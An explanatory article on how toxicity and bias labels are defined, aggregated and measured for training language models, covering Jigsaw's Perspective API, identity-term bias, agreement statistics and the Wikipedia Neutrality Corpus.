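# Toxic, Biased or Neutral: Passage Labels as Training Data for Language Models

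## What a passage label is and how it enters training

A passage label is a single category that a person or a program assigns to a whole piece of text, such as a sentence, a comment, a web page or a chatbot's answer. The category might be toxic or non-toxic, biased or neutral, or safe or unsafe. The label does not show which words led to it. People who assign labels are called annotators, and a language model that assigns them is called a model labeller.

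Online platforms use passage labels to moderate comments. Developers of language models also train classifiers on labelled passages, then use the classifiers' outputs to help decide which text a model learns from and which of its answers to reward. The labels most often cover toxicity, which in most datasets means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion.

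### One comment under several definitions

A commenter on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, wrote that a "mask sprite is beyond horrid, I might have something that could do better". A sprite is a small image, usually from a game. The remark is rude about the image, not about the person who presumably drew it.

*The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025), a study of GitHub discussions, counts the sprite comment as toxic. Two of its researchers sorted 532 toxic comments into ten types. Some comments fitted none of them, so the researchers added a type for anger, frustration or profanity aimed at software and other products, with the sprite comment as their example. The codebook in *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026), a study of the Chinese platform Weibo, leads more naturally to a non-toxic label. It defines a comment as toxic if the writer personally uses an insult,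 contempt, profanity, a threat or something comparably hostile, and it treats criticism as non-toxic. A strict annotator might hear contempt in "beyond horrid", but most would probably call it criticism.

Even with a single definition, a comment's label can depend on whether the conditions are joined by "and" or "or". Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the toxicity scorer Perspective API, publicly defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw's instructions to annotators treated either condition as enough. The sprite comment is rude, so it is toxic under those instructions. Under the public definition it must also be likely to drive people away, and the half-offer of help at the end makes that less likely.

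Hate speech is a narrower category. Under the narrow definitions in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), it includes insults and profanity only when they target an identity group. According to Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, the same utterance can carry different labels in different datasets without anyone being inconsistent.

Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had three language models label the same texts under competing published definitions. On 600 randomly drawn comments, swapping one definition of hate speech for another changed 2.9% to 5.0% of the labels, depending on the model, while rewording a definition changed 1.4% to 2.2%. Because few comments were labelled hateful under any definition, even these small changes could greatly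 alter the size of the category. One of the models, Gemma 4 31B, labelled 0.3% of the comments as hateful under the narrowest definition and 2.8% under the broadest, or roughly 2 comments against 17, about a ninefold increase.

### From votes to a score

Suppose ten annotators read the sprite comment under one of these definitions and six call it toxic. Dataset builders usually combine the votes into one label by majority vote, which keeps the most common answer, so they would store this comment as a 1, meaning toxic. When there are few annotators, the rule for ties starts to matter. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) analysed 1.25 million news comments, about two thirds of which had four annotators. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its annotators called it toxic, so a two-two split was enough. By that rule, 7.6% of the comments were toxic.

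A classifier learns from many such pairs of passage and label, and for a new passage it outputs a score between 0 and 1. Its training consists of reducing a loss, a number that grows as the score departs from the label. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the standard choice, the cross-entropy loss:

L = −[ y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ) ]

Here ŷ is the classifier's score and y is the label, 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic, so one of the two terms is always zero. When the label is 1, the loss is −log ŷ, which is zero for a score of 1 and grows without limit as the score approaches 0. A score of 0.70 gives a loss of 0.36 if the label is 1 and 1.2 if the label is 0. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers in small steps, in the direction that lowers the average loss. In logistic regression, the simplest classifier of this kind, each adjustment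 is proportional to ŷ − y, the gap between score and label.

When a comment receives its label by six votes to four, the four dissenting votes don't affect training unless the developers use a soft label, which is the share of annotators who chose the category (here 0.6). Without soft labels, the comment changes the classifier exactly as much as one labeled by ten votes to none, provided the two have the same features and the classifier gives them the same score.

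Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.62 to a similar comment that no annotator has read. Developers need a threshold, the score above which they treat a passage as toxic. The comment is toxic under Jurafsky and Martin's default of 0.5, but not under the 0.7 that many toxicity studies have used. Hartmann and colleagues call such thresholds ad hoc. They also caution that, without further calibration, the score doesn't correspond to how severe a passage is or how many annotators would object to it. A comment that scores 0.9 is not necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.7, and may only be more typical of toxic comments.

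### Measuring agreement

If annotators disagree about the sprite comment, they will disagree about others, and a dataset's makers usually report how often. The raw percentage flatters them when one category is rare. Two people who each flagged one passage in a hundred at random would still agree on about 98% of passages, nearly all of them passages that neither flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Take two annotators who each flag 20 of 100 passages as toxic and give the same verdict on 84:

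| | B: toxic | B: non-toxic |
|---|---|---|
| A: toxic | 12 | 8 |
| A: non-toxic | 8 | 72 |

If each had flagged 20% at random, both would have said "toxic" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of passages and "non-toxic" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, for a chance agreement of 0.68. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. The 84% figure also overstates how well the annotators agreed on which passages were toxic, since the table shows that both flagged only 12 of the 28 passages flagged by at least one of them.

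Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement, and it can handle more than two annotators and missing labels. *The Landscape of Toxicity* reports an alpha of 0.35 between its two researchers when they sorted toxic comments into types. This was harder than a yes-or-no judgment because a comment could belong to several types at once.

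Model labellers agree with themselves far more than with people. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. Repeated runs of one model on the same version of the task gave a median kappa of 0.91, using a variant of kappa for more than two sets of labels. Changing the version, for instance by presenting six tweets at once instead of one, lowered it to 0.76. Agreement with the human majority was 0.54. Although the definitions stayed the same throughout, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across combinations of model and task version.

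Stricter instructions help annotators agree. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (Hou, 2024) reports higher agreement between human and model annotators with prescriptive criteria than the original datasets had with descriptive ones. A strict rule would lead everyone to label the sprite comment the same way, but that would not show that the rule was a good one.

A high kappa does not rule out a systematic error either. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, flagged 12% of non-toxic comments that lacked "you" or related words and 51% of those with four or more. A single human annotator flagged 6% and 10%. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so toxicity seemed to rise by 0.93 percentage points with every level of reply under Haiku's labels, while the crowd's labels showed a slight fall. Kappa cannot reveal such an error because it pools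 all comments. Yue and Vance proved that a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged exactly as many comments as the crowd could still report anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. The worry is that a classifier trained on such labels will reproduce the error despite their high kappa.

### When the category is rare

Toxic text is a small part of most large collections, so a classifier can flag more harmless passages than toxic ones even if it catches most of the toxic text. If 1% of 1,000,000 passages are toxic, a classifier that catches 90% of the toxic passages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 9,000 toxic passages and 49,500 harmless ones. Only about 15% of the 58,500 flagged passages are toxic.

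That share is the classifier's precision, and the 90% is its recall. On a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless passages, the same classifier would have a precision of about 95%, so a developer who tested it only on that set would overestimate its precision on data where toxic passages are rarer. Raising the threshold usually improves precision but reduces recall.

Real base rates can be lower still. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from a single day and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, the imaginary classifier's precision falls to about 5%. None of the real classifiers they tested had a threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. Many of the false alarms were offensive tweets that attacked no protected group. On average,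 these made up 38% of the tweets with the top 0.5% of scores. Still, about half of the hateful tweets ranked within the top 3.2%, which is good enough to help human moderators decide where to look first, but much less suitable for a developer who wants to delete everything above a threshold without human review.

### What one label leaves out

A label on the sprite comment doesn't show whether the reason for it was the word "horrid", the implied boast, or both together. An annotator could instead mark particular words. Researchers ran a shared task on this in 2021, called Toxic Spans, and Perspective API lists later work that identifies the words responsible for a toxic rating and suggests a civil alternative.

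Whether labels apply to single words or whole documents matters in training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models without harming their knowledge of biology. Removing individual flagged words weakened the models' grasp of medical text as much as removing whole flagged documents did, but it harmed their knowledge of biology less, because a document with one medical sentence may otherwise be useful. It is less clear whether the same would hold for toxicity. The word "horrid" is harmless in most sentences, so marking it might teach a model very little.

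A preference is another kind of judgement. The annotator reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. This ranks the answers without categorizing them, so even if both are insulting, one is still marked as better. Passage labels would give both answers the same label, which would show that neither was acceptable but not which was worse.

Annotators also often see a comment without the conversation around it. Berezin and colleagues note that this leaves out who is speaking, to whom, and what has passed between them before. A slur may be an attack, a sign of solidarity within a group, or a quotation in somebody's complaint about abuse. Annotators disagree even on how to label "I don't like you". In the sprite example, it would help to know whether the artist was a stranger to the commenter, an old friend, or the commenter themselves.

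### Four routes into a language model

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, it learns to do this with the same kind of loss as the classifier, treating every possible token as a category. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. That is too much text for any team of annotators to read, but a classifier can process it, so a few hundred thousand human labels may determine how a collection many thousands of times larger is labeled.

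During pretraining, a model also learns habits that nobody chose. If sentences about professors often continue with "he", the model learns to continue them that way. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, selected dataset, such as instructions paired with good responses. Jurafsky and Martin also describe fine-tuning as a common way to make a classifier, by training a pretrained model further on labelled text.

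Passage labels reach a language model by four routes:

- Fine-tuning or steering: developers train the model further on passages from a chosen category, or use labelled text to shift its choice of tokens while it writes.
- Filtering: they remove passages from the training data because of their label or score.
- Marking: they keep the flagged passages and add a control token, a special symbol that tells the model which category the text belongs to.
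- Rewarding: they label the model's own answers, turn the labels into a numerical reward, and train the model to write answers that earn more of it.

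## Toxic comments: the Jigsaw labels and Perspective API

Many of the toxicity labels that reach language models by these routes go back to two collections of comments that crowdworkers labelled for Jigsaw, one from Wikipedia's discussion pages and one from news sites. Jigsaw trained Perspective API partly on Wikipedia comments and offered it from 2017 as a free web service that takes a piece of text from another program and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

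### Ten opinions on each Wikipedia comment

The Wikipedia collection started as a study of personal attacks. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) took comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and one another, and asked crowdworkers, "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" They had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement.

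Only about 1% of talk-page comments are attacks, so a random sample would have given a classifier very few to learn from. The researchers labelled 37,611 random comments, of which 0.9% were attacks. They added 78,126 comments posted by users whom moderators had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. In the combined set of 115,737 comments, 11.7% were attacks, about thirteen times the rate in the random sample, and two thirds of the comments came from the blocked users.

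At least ten workers judged each comment. They first had to pass a short test, which excluded roughly the worst 2%. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, similar to other crowdsourced studies of abuse but far from consensus. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledge that they knew little about their 4,053 annotators, whose idea of a personal attack may differ from that of Wikipedia's editors.

Each comment had ten votes, so the researchers could compare majority labels with soft labels. They trained four types of classifier on each kind of label and measured the results by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment. Soft labels gave the higher AUC for all four types, even though the test was to predict the majority's verdict. For the best type, AUC rose only slightly, from 0.959 to 0.966, but the correlation between its scores and the share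 of annotators who saw an attack rose from 0.59 to 0.68. The minority votes therefore held information that is lost in a majority label.

The score's meaning also depends on the training labels. It estimates the share of annotators who would call the comment an attack if the model was trained on soft labels, or the probability that most of them would if it was trained on majority labels. A comment that eight in ten annotators would call an attack should therefore score about 0.8 with soft labels and close to 1 with majority labels.

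Wulczyn and colleagues ran their best classifier over all 63 million comments in their corpus. It predicted the verdict of ten annotators slightly better than the pooled votes of three other annotators did. But at the threshold they chose, its precision and recall on random comments were both 0.63, so more than a third of the comments it flagged were not attacks according to most annotators.

Crowdworkers later also labelled Wikipedia comments for toxicity. According to Jigsaw's *Research* page, 5,000 workers labelled about 160,000 comments. Jigsaw used this collection for a public contest on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate model, and about 4,500 teams took part. According to the brief for a later contest, *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, majority voting "discards meaningful information". Raters in that contest compared pairs of comments instead.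 Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) went back to 1,983 posts from the first contest and kept every annotator's label separate. Five annotations per post were enough to capture meaningful disagreement.

### Shares instead of verdicts

The second collection comes from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites that closed in 2017 and left its comments in a public archive. Raters labeled each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting dataset of 1.8 million comments with toxicity labels, 8% of them toxic. For 450,000 of the comments, raters also marked the genders, religions, ethnicities and other identities mentioned in the text.

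Jigsaw published these labels as soft labels. Papers With Code 2's *Civil Comments* page explains that the target in the second Kaggle contest was the share of raters who considered the comment toxic. Nearly 9,000 people rated the comments, and most comments had between three and ten raters, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic comments*. The soft labels are therefore less precise than they look. With three raters, the share can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so a single rater can move a comment's label by a third of the scale.

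Perspective also offered scores based on the decisions of professional moderators at the New York Times. The newspaper gave Jigsaw 16 million comments that its moderators had tagged over the years for their own use. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, list the resulting categories, which include "incoherent", "unsubstantial" and "likely to reject". A former editor told them that most rejected comments carried a single tag, "inflammatory", and that the staff would have used finer tags if they had known the tags would become training data. Other news outlets then used the "likely to reject" score to select good comments, so their selections partly reflected the Times's taste.

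### Rude, or likely to make people leave

Jigsaw's public definition required a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but its raters could label a comment toxic if it met either condition. Rieder and Skop quote the raters' instruction, which lists rude, disrespectful and unreasonable comments and then adds "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". The word "otherwise" suggests that its writer saw rudeness as one way of making people leave. If every rude comment did that, the two definitions would differ only over polite comments that make people leave.

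Suppose, though, that among 100 comments six are rude and off-putting, three are rude in a way nobody minds, such as swearing between friends, and one is polite but so condescending that people leave the discussion. Raters who follow the instruction will label all ten as toxic, but only the first six are toxic under the public definition. A classifier that reproduced the raters' labels perfectly would be wrong about four of its ten flags by that definition, and testing it against those raters' labels would not reveal the errors.

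A classifier is also likely to learn the part of the definition about rudeness better than the part about making people leave a discussion. Rude words appear in the text, but nobody recorded whether anyone left. The raters had to guess, and they read each comment without the conversation around it. A classifier trained on their answers would probably learn little about departures beyond what it could infer from the vocabulary.

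The evidence is mixed on whether toxicity drives people away. Jigsaw's case started with women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign, and Jigsaw cited a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. Wulczyn and colleagues cite a Wikimedia Foundation survey in which 54% of those who had experienced harassment said they participated less in the project where it happened.

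Hartmann and colleagues contrast this with other findings. In an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there and how much they read. Rathje and colleagues (2021) found that hostility to an opposing group was the strongest predictor of shares on Facebook and retweets on Twitter. Saveski and colleagues (2021) found that toxic Twitter conversations had larger and deeper reply trees than others.

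These findings conflict with the surveys less than they seem to. Someone can scroll for longer through a feed full of quarrels and still decide not to post, and a long reply tree may consist of two people fighting after everyone else has gone. The target of an insult also has more reason to leave than a bystander who enjoys watching. The evidence does undermine the idea that a comment affects everyone the same way. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Jigsaw's definition treats something that depends on the reader as a property of the text. That seems right, because a single score per comment can't record which readers would leave.

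### "I am a gay man"

Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave high toxicity scores to the sentence "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the training data, 127,820 Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

Bayes' rule converts these figures into the share of comments containing a given word that are toxic, which is closer to what the classifier learned. This share equals the word's frequency in toxic comments, times the overall toxic share, divided by the word's frequency in all comments. In a test set drawn from the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set was similar, the toxic share for "gay" was 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 58%. The last column below gives the same calculation for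 some other terms. The results are approximate because the published frequencies are rounded.

| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Implied toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | 9% |

So the classifier could learn the error even if every individual label was correct. People often used "gay" as an insult, raters labelled those comments as toxic, and the word became a useful cue for toxicity. The classifier could in principle take context into account, but it saw too few harmless uses of the word for the mistake to add much to its training loss. A short sentence such as "I am a gay man" also contains little that would lower the score. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco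 and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler example, in which toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic.

Dixon and colleagues tried to repair the classifier by adding harmless text to its training data. They took 4,620 passages containing the affected terms from Wikipedia articles, enough to bring the toxic share of examples with each term back to the average. They balanced comments of different lengths separately, because toxic comments tend to be short. They assumed that encyclopedia text is non-toxic, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were.

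To measure the effect they wrote templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___", and filled them with about 50 identity terms, which made 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then calculated, for each term, how far its rate of false alarms lay from the overall rate, and added up the gaps:

Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

Here FPR is the share of all harmless sentences that the classifier flagged, and FPRₜ is the same share among sentences with the term t. Rebalancing cut the sum by 29%. Adding 4,620 random Wikipedia passages raised it by 5%, so the improvement did not come simply from having more data. AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 before rebalancing to 0.959 after.

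The repair depends on which identity terms the researchers thought to include. They compiled the list by hand and added no extra harmless examples for words that weren't on it.

### Comparing scores across groups

Both a single AUC for the whole test set and a separate AUC for each group can hide this kind of error. If a classifier raises the toxicity score of every sentence about gay people by the same amount, the toxic ones still score higher than the harmless ones, so the AUC for that group stays high. The error appears only when harmless sentences about gay people are compared with toxic sentences about others.

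Borkan and colleagues therefore proposed several measures for each group. One compares toxic and harmless comments within the group. Another compares the group's harmless comments with toxic comments from the rest of the data, and a low value warns of false alarms. A third does the reverse, to detect attacks on the group that score too low. They applied these to the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model, using the template sentences:

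| Term | Within the group, version 1 | Harmless in group against toxic elsewhere, version 1 | The same, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

A value of 0.43 is worse than chance. It means that a harmless sentence containing the word "homosexual" scored as more toxic than a toxic sentence without it more often than not, even though the within-group figure was high, at 0.98. Most of this problem was gone by the sixth version, for which Jigsaw had added harmless examples.

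The improvement was smaller on real comments and showed mainly in those under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most text. Scores changed much less across comments of all lengths. They did not improve for short comments about black and Asian people, two groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples.

All these measures treat the raters' labels as correct. In the Civil Comments data, 28% of comments that mention gay people are labelled toxic, against 8% overall. Some of that gap surely reflects real abuse. But if raters were also quicker to see toxicity in comments about gay people, a classifier that copied them would still do well on every measure. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that the bias might come from the users, the raters or the way comments were selected, and that their method depends on reliable labels.

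Outsiders have even less information. Hartmann and colleagues complain that Jigsaw never documented who annotated Perspective's training data. They found that Perspective over-flagged African-American English, for instance, but couldn't tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of text caused this. The public release of the Wikipedia toxicity labels, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, includes some demographic data on the crowdworkers, but it covers only a small part of Perspective's training data, since the later multilingual model had 38 million training records.

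### What a score of 0.7 meant

Researchers came to rely on Perspective for far more than moderating comments. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing it with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering pretraining data | 29 |
| Criticising the tool itself | 18 |

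The 140 papers in the middle three rows used Perspective scores as evidence for something else. The 83 comparisons often could not test whether that evidence was reliable. Where a benchmark contained toxicity labels, they usually came from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data, so a good result showed that the classifier had learned the scheme. Other benchmarks measured something other than toxicity. For example, Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress matched human labels for political incivility poorly at every threshold. The best F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low, was 0.33.

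The number itself was easy to misread. Jigsaw described it as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic, but it normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose, generously, that the scores were exactly right for such a dataset. A score of 0.7 would then mean odds of 7 to 3. In the Civil Comments data, where 8% of comments are toxic, the odds for the same comment would be

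(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.08 / 0.92) ≈ 0.20

which is a probability of about 17%. Where 1% of comments are toxic, it would be just over 2%.

Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult at the end of a long comment didn't affect the score. Its published documentation doesn't mention this limit. Perspective also rated an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

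The scores also changed over time. Early models had version numbers, so Borkan and colleagues could compare the first with the sixth. Jigsaw later retrained the model without publishing a version number or a list of changes. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023), whose results Hartmann and colleagues report, rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings for testing language models. The prompts had not changed, but about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic.

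The newer scores may well have been better, since slurs and coded language change and a classifier gets worse if nobody updates it. But researchers compared new results with old ones as if the same version of Perspective had produced both. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 language models in a well-known benchmark, the ranking changed. A developer who tested a new model with the current Perspective and took a rival's score from an older paper could have reported progress that came entirely from Jigsaw's retraining.

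### One tool for labels, filters and grades

In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. She also warned against filtering too much. People harass some groups so often that removing toxic text can remove much of the text about those groups, and the model may then be unable to talk about them.

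Using the same tool to filter the training data and evaluate the model makes the problem worse. If Perspective scores harmless sentences about gay people too high, a developer who filters with it removes many of those sentences, and the resulting model produces less text about gay people. When the developer then scores the model's output with Perspective, it triggers fewer false alarms than the output of a model that discusses the subject sensibly, so the filtering seems to have worked better than it did. Evaluation by humans, or by a classifier with different faults, might reveal the error.

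Researchers also used Perspective's scores as training labels for new toxicity classifiers and for methods of steering language models, then used Perspective to evaluate the results. Hartmann and colleagues describe this as a loop in which the field's working definition of toxicity shrank to one system's threshold. A classifier that correctly labelled a harmless sentence as non-toxic would have scored lower if Perspective had rated that sentence toxic.

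Nobody yet knows how much damage this did. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their case for a self-reinforcing loop is based on qualitative evidence and their survey of papers. The survey shows that researchers used Perspective at every stage, but it doesn't track an individual model through all of those stages or measure how its errors grew.

They also concede that Perspective did better than academic hate-speech classifiers on real-world data, although all of them did poorly. Other classifiers of the period also ignored context, and academic ones over-flagged African-American English too. Jigsaw published its own bias results and then ran a public contest to reduce the bias, which few companies would do. Because of this openness, Perspective's faults are unusually well documented, and the authors caution that the amount of criticism doesn't show that it was worse than tools nobody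 can inspect. Jigsaw also advised against fully automated moderation because such models always make some mistakes. Developers do something quite similar when they filter a training corpus by score and no person checks what they remove.

### The closure and Detoxify

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the decision to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and says Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another service. After that date, nobody will be able to use Perspective to score new text or rerun old text to check an earlier result.

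To preserve some of Perspective's output, Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including Civil Comments and RealToxicityPrompts, between May and August 2026. They published the scores with identifiers that let others match them to the original texts. Researchers can compare future classifiers with these scores, but can't use them to determine what an earlier version of Perspective would have given. Hartmann and colleagues have also asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines.

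Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative to Perspective. Its developers trained it on data from the three Jigsaw contests, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and the raters' judgements. Researchers can keep a copy of the model and rerun it years later, which avoids the problem of silent retraining. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. The developers warn in the documentation that it tends to score profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", and that it may be biased against vulnerable minorities. Similar scores from Perspective and Detoxify are to be expected, since both learned from labels collected under the same scheme.

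## Biased or neutral: labels from Wikipedia edits and news sentences

Jigsaw's raters disagreed about which comments were toxic, but most of them probably started from a similar idea of rudeness. "Biased" is vaguer, and it has at least three different meanings across datasets that divide text into biased and neutral.

Slanted wording pushes readers towards a judgement that the facts alone don't settle. For example, a Wikipedia contributor wrote that most of a video game's gameplay was "pilfered from" another game, and an editor changed this to "based on". Political leaning is the side that a text, speaker or news outlet tends to favour. AllSides, a website that compares news coverage, rates outlets as left, center or right. A stereotype is an assumption about a group of people. The sentence "A lead programmer usually spends his career mired in obscurity" contains one, because "his" presupposes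 that lead programmers are men.

Slanted wording, political leaning and stereotypes can easily occur separately. The word "pilfered" is slanted but isn't political, and a partisan outlet can print a neutral sentence. The two best-known sets of sentences, the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus and BABE, mostly cover slanted wording, although the Wikipedia corpus also contains some stereotypes. The AllSides ratings cover political leaning, and test sets such as BBQ and StereoSet measure whether language models rely on stereotypes. A developer who trains a "bias classifier" on data for one kind of bias shouldn't expect it to catch the others.

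### An editor's correction as a label

Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, editors should avoid stating opinions as facts and should prefer nonjudgmental language. An editor who rewrites a sentence and cites this policy has in effect labelled the old version as biased and the new one as neutral. Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, turned such edits into the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus.

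They found 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 in which the editor gave a reason related to neutrality. They discarded revisions that changed more than one sentence, only a few characters or more than half of the words, along with those that fixed grammar or added references. They then matched old sentences to new ones by their overlap in wording, which left 181,496 pairs. Another 385,639 sentences count as neutral because the editor corrected a sentence next to them but did not change them.

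The researchers sorted 500 of the pairs by hand. In about 58%, the editor had corrected framing, meaning words that carry a point of view, such as "pilfered". In another 25%, the editor had corrected wording that made a claim seem more or less believable. For example, the headline "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician" takes for granted that he was unprincipled, while "described as" does not. About 12% corrected assumptions about a group, and the remaining 6% had nothing to do with bias. One such edit, from elsewhere in the corpus, only changed the name of a battle.

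The labels cost almost nothing, and they come from people who know the policy. Editors with less than a month's experience made 15% of the neutralising edits, against 34% of edits in general. But each label is one editor's decision, so nobody can calculate an agreement statistic for the corpus. An untouched sentence may be neutral, or the editor may not have got round to it. Some corrections are also open to dispute, such as the one that changed marriage from a "holy union" to a "personal union".

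Comparing the two versions of a sentence shows which words the editor objected to, which an ordinary passage label doesn't. Pryzant and colleagues used this to train a model with two parts. A detector gives each word a probability of being biased. It learns from the pairs, with a label of 1 for every word that the editor changed or deleted and 0 for the rest. The second part reads the sentence as a series of vectors, one per word, and writes a new sentence. The researchers link the two by adding a learned vector v to each word's vector h, in proportion to the detector's probability p:

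h′ᵢ = hᵢ + pᵢ · v

A word with a probability near 0 keeps its vector almost unchanged, and the model learns to copy such words. The researchers first trained the writing part to restore neutral sentences after slightly shuffling their words and removing about a quarter of them. When they later trained both parts together, they gave 1.3 times the usual weight to words that appeared only in the corrected sentence, because otherwise a model that only copied its input would already have had a fairly low loss.

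They trained the model on 53,803 pairs that differed by a single word and tested it on 1,000 more. It reproduced the editor's sentence exactly in 45.8% of cases. Deleting the word with the highest probability achieved 38.2%, so much of what the model could learn from these labels was when to delete something. Exact matching is a harsh test, because about 40% of a sample of 50 errors by this model and a simpler one were acceptable neutral versions that differed from the editor's. Crowdworkers who compared the versions without knowing which was the original rated the model's sentences 0.47 points less biased than the originals on a scale from −2 to 2, and the editors' corrections 0.55 points less biased.

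The detector also identified the word the editor had changed in 76% of sentences, compared with 54% for crowdworkers. It had learned which words editors tend to change but not how to check facts, so it would flag "exposed" whether or not anyone had exposed anything. Pryzant and colleagues concede that a better system would recognize when a presupposition is true. In one pair, the editor changed a man's "exploitation" of leased labour to "use". If he did exploit the workers, the neutral version omits an important fact.

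### General-purpose models as Wikipedia editors

In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could apply the policy without training on edits. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral Medium 300 sentences from the corpus, half biased originals and half corrections. The best combination of model and instructions was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the models Wikipedia's full policy instead of a minimal definition made no significant difference, and neither did ten worked examples.

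The models also made different errors. Without examples, GPT-3.5 labelled 83% of the sentences as biased, while Mistral Medium tended to label them neutral. The models did best on sentences with an obviously subjective word, but they sometimes relied on such words too much. For example, GPT-4 marked one sentence as biased for stating an opinion as fact, although the writer was only reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite.

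These models are more than two years old, and current ones may well do better. But a perfect score would mean predicting what one editor did, even when that editor was careless. A later audit, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), used models to rate whole articles from Wikipedia and its AI-generated rival on a five-point scale of bias for or against. When the researchers reworded the instructions, 86% of the ratings stayed the same and only about 4% flipped between positive and negative. The ratings are therefore fairly stable, but this doesn't show that they are correct.

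Rewriting went better than detection. GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed from the same sentences, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had also removed. Not counting common words such as "the", GPT-4 changed about 14 words per sentence, mostly by adding, and the editors changed about four, mostly by deleting. When GPT-4 was told to change only what was necessary, the 37% share rose, but only to 47%.

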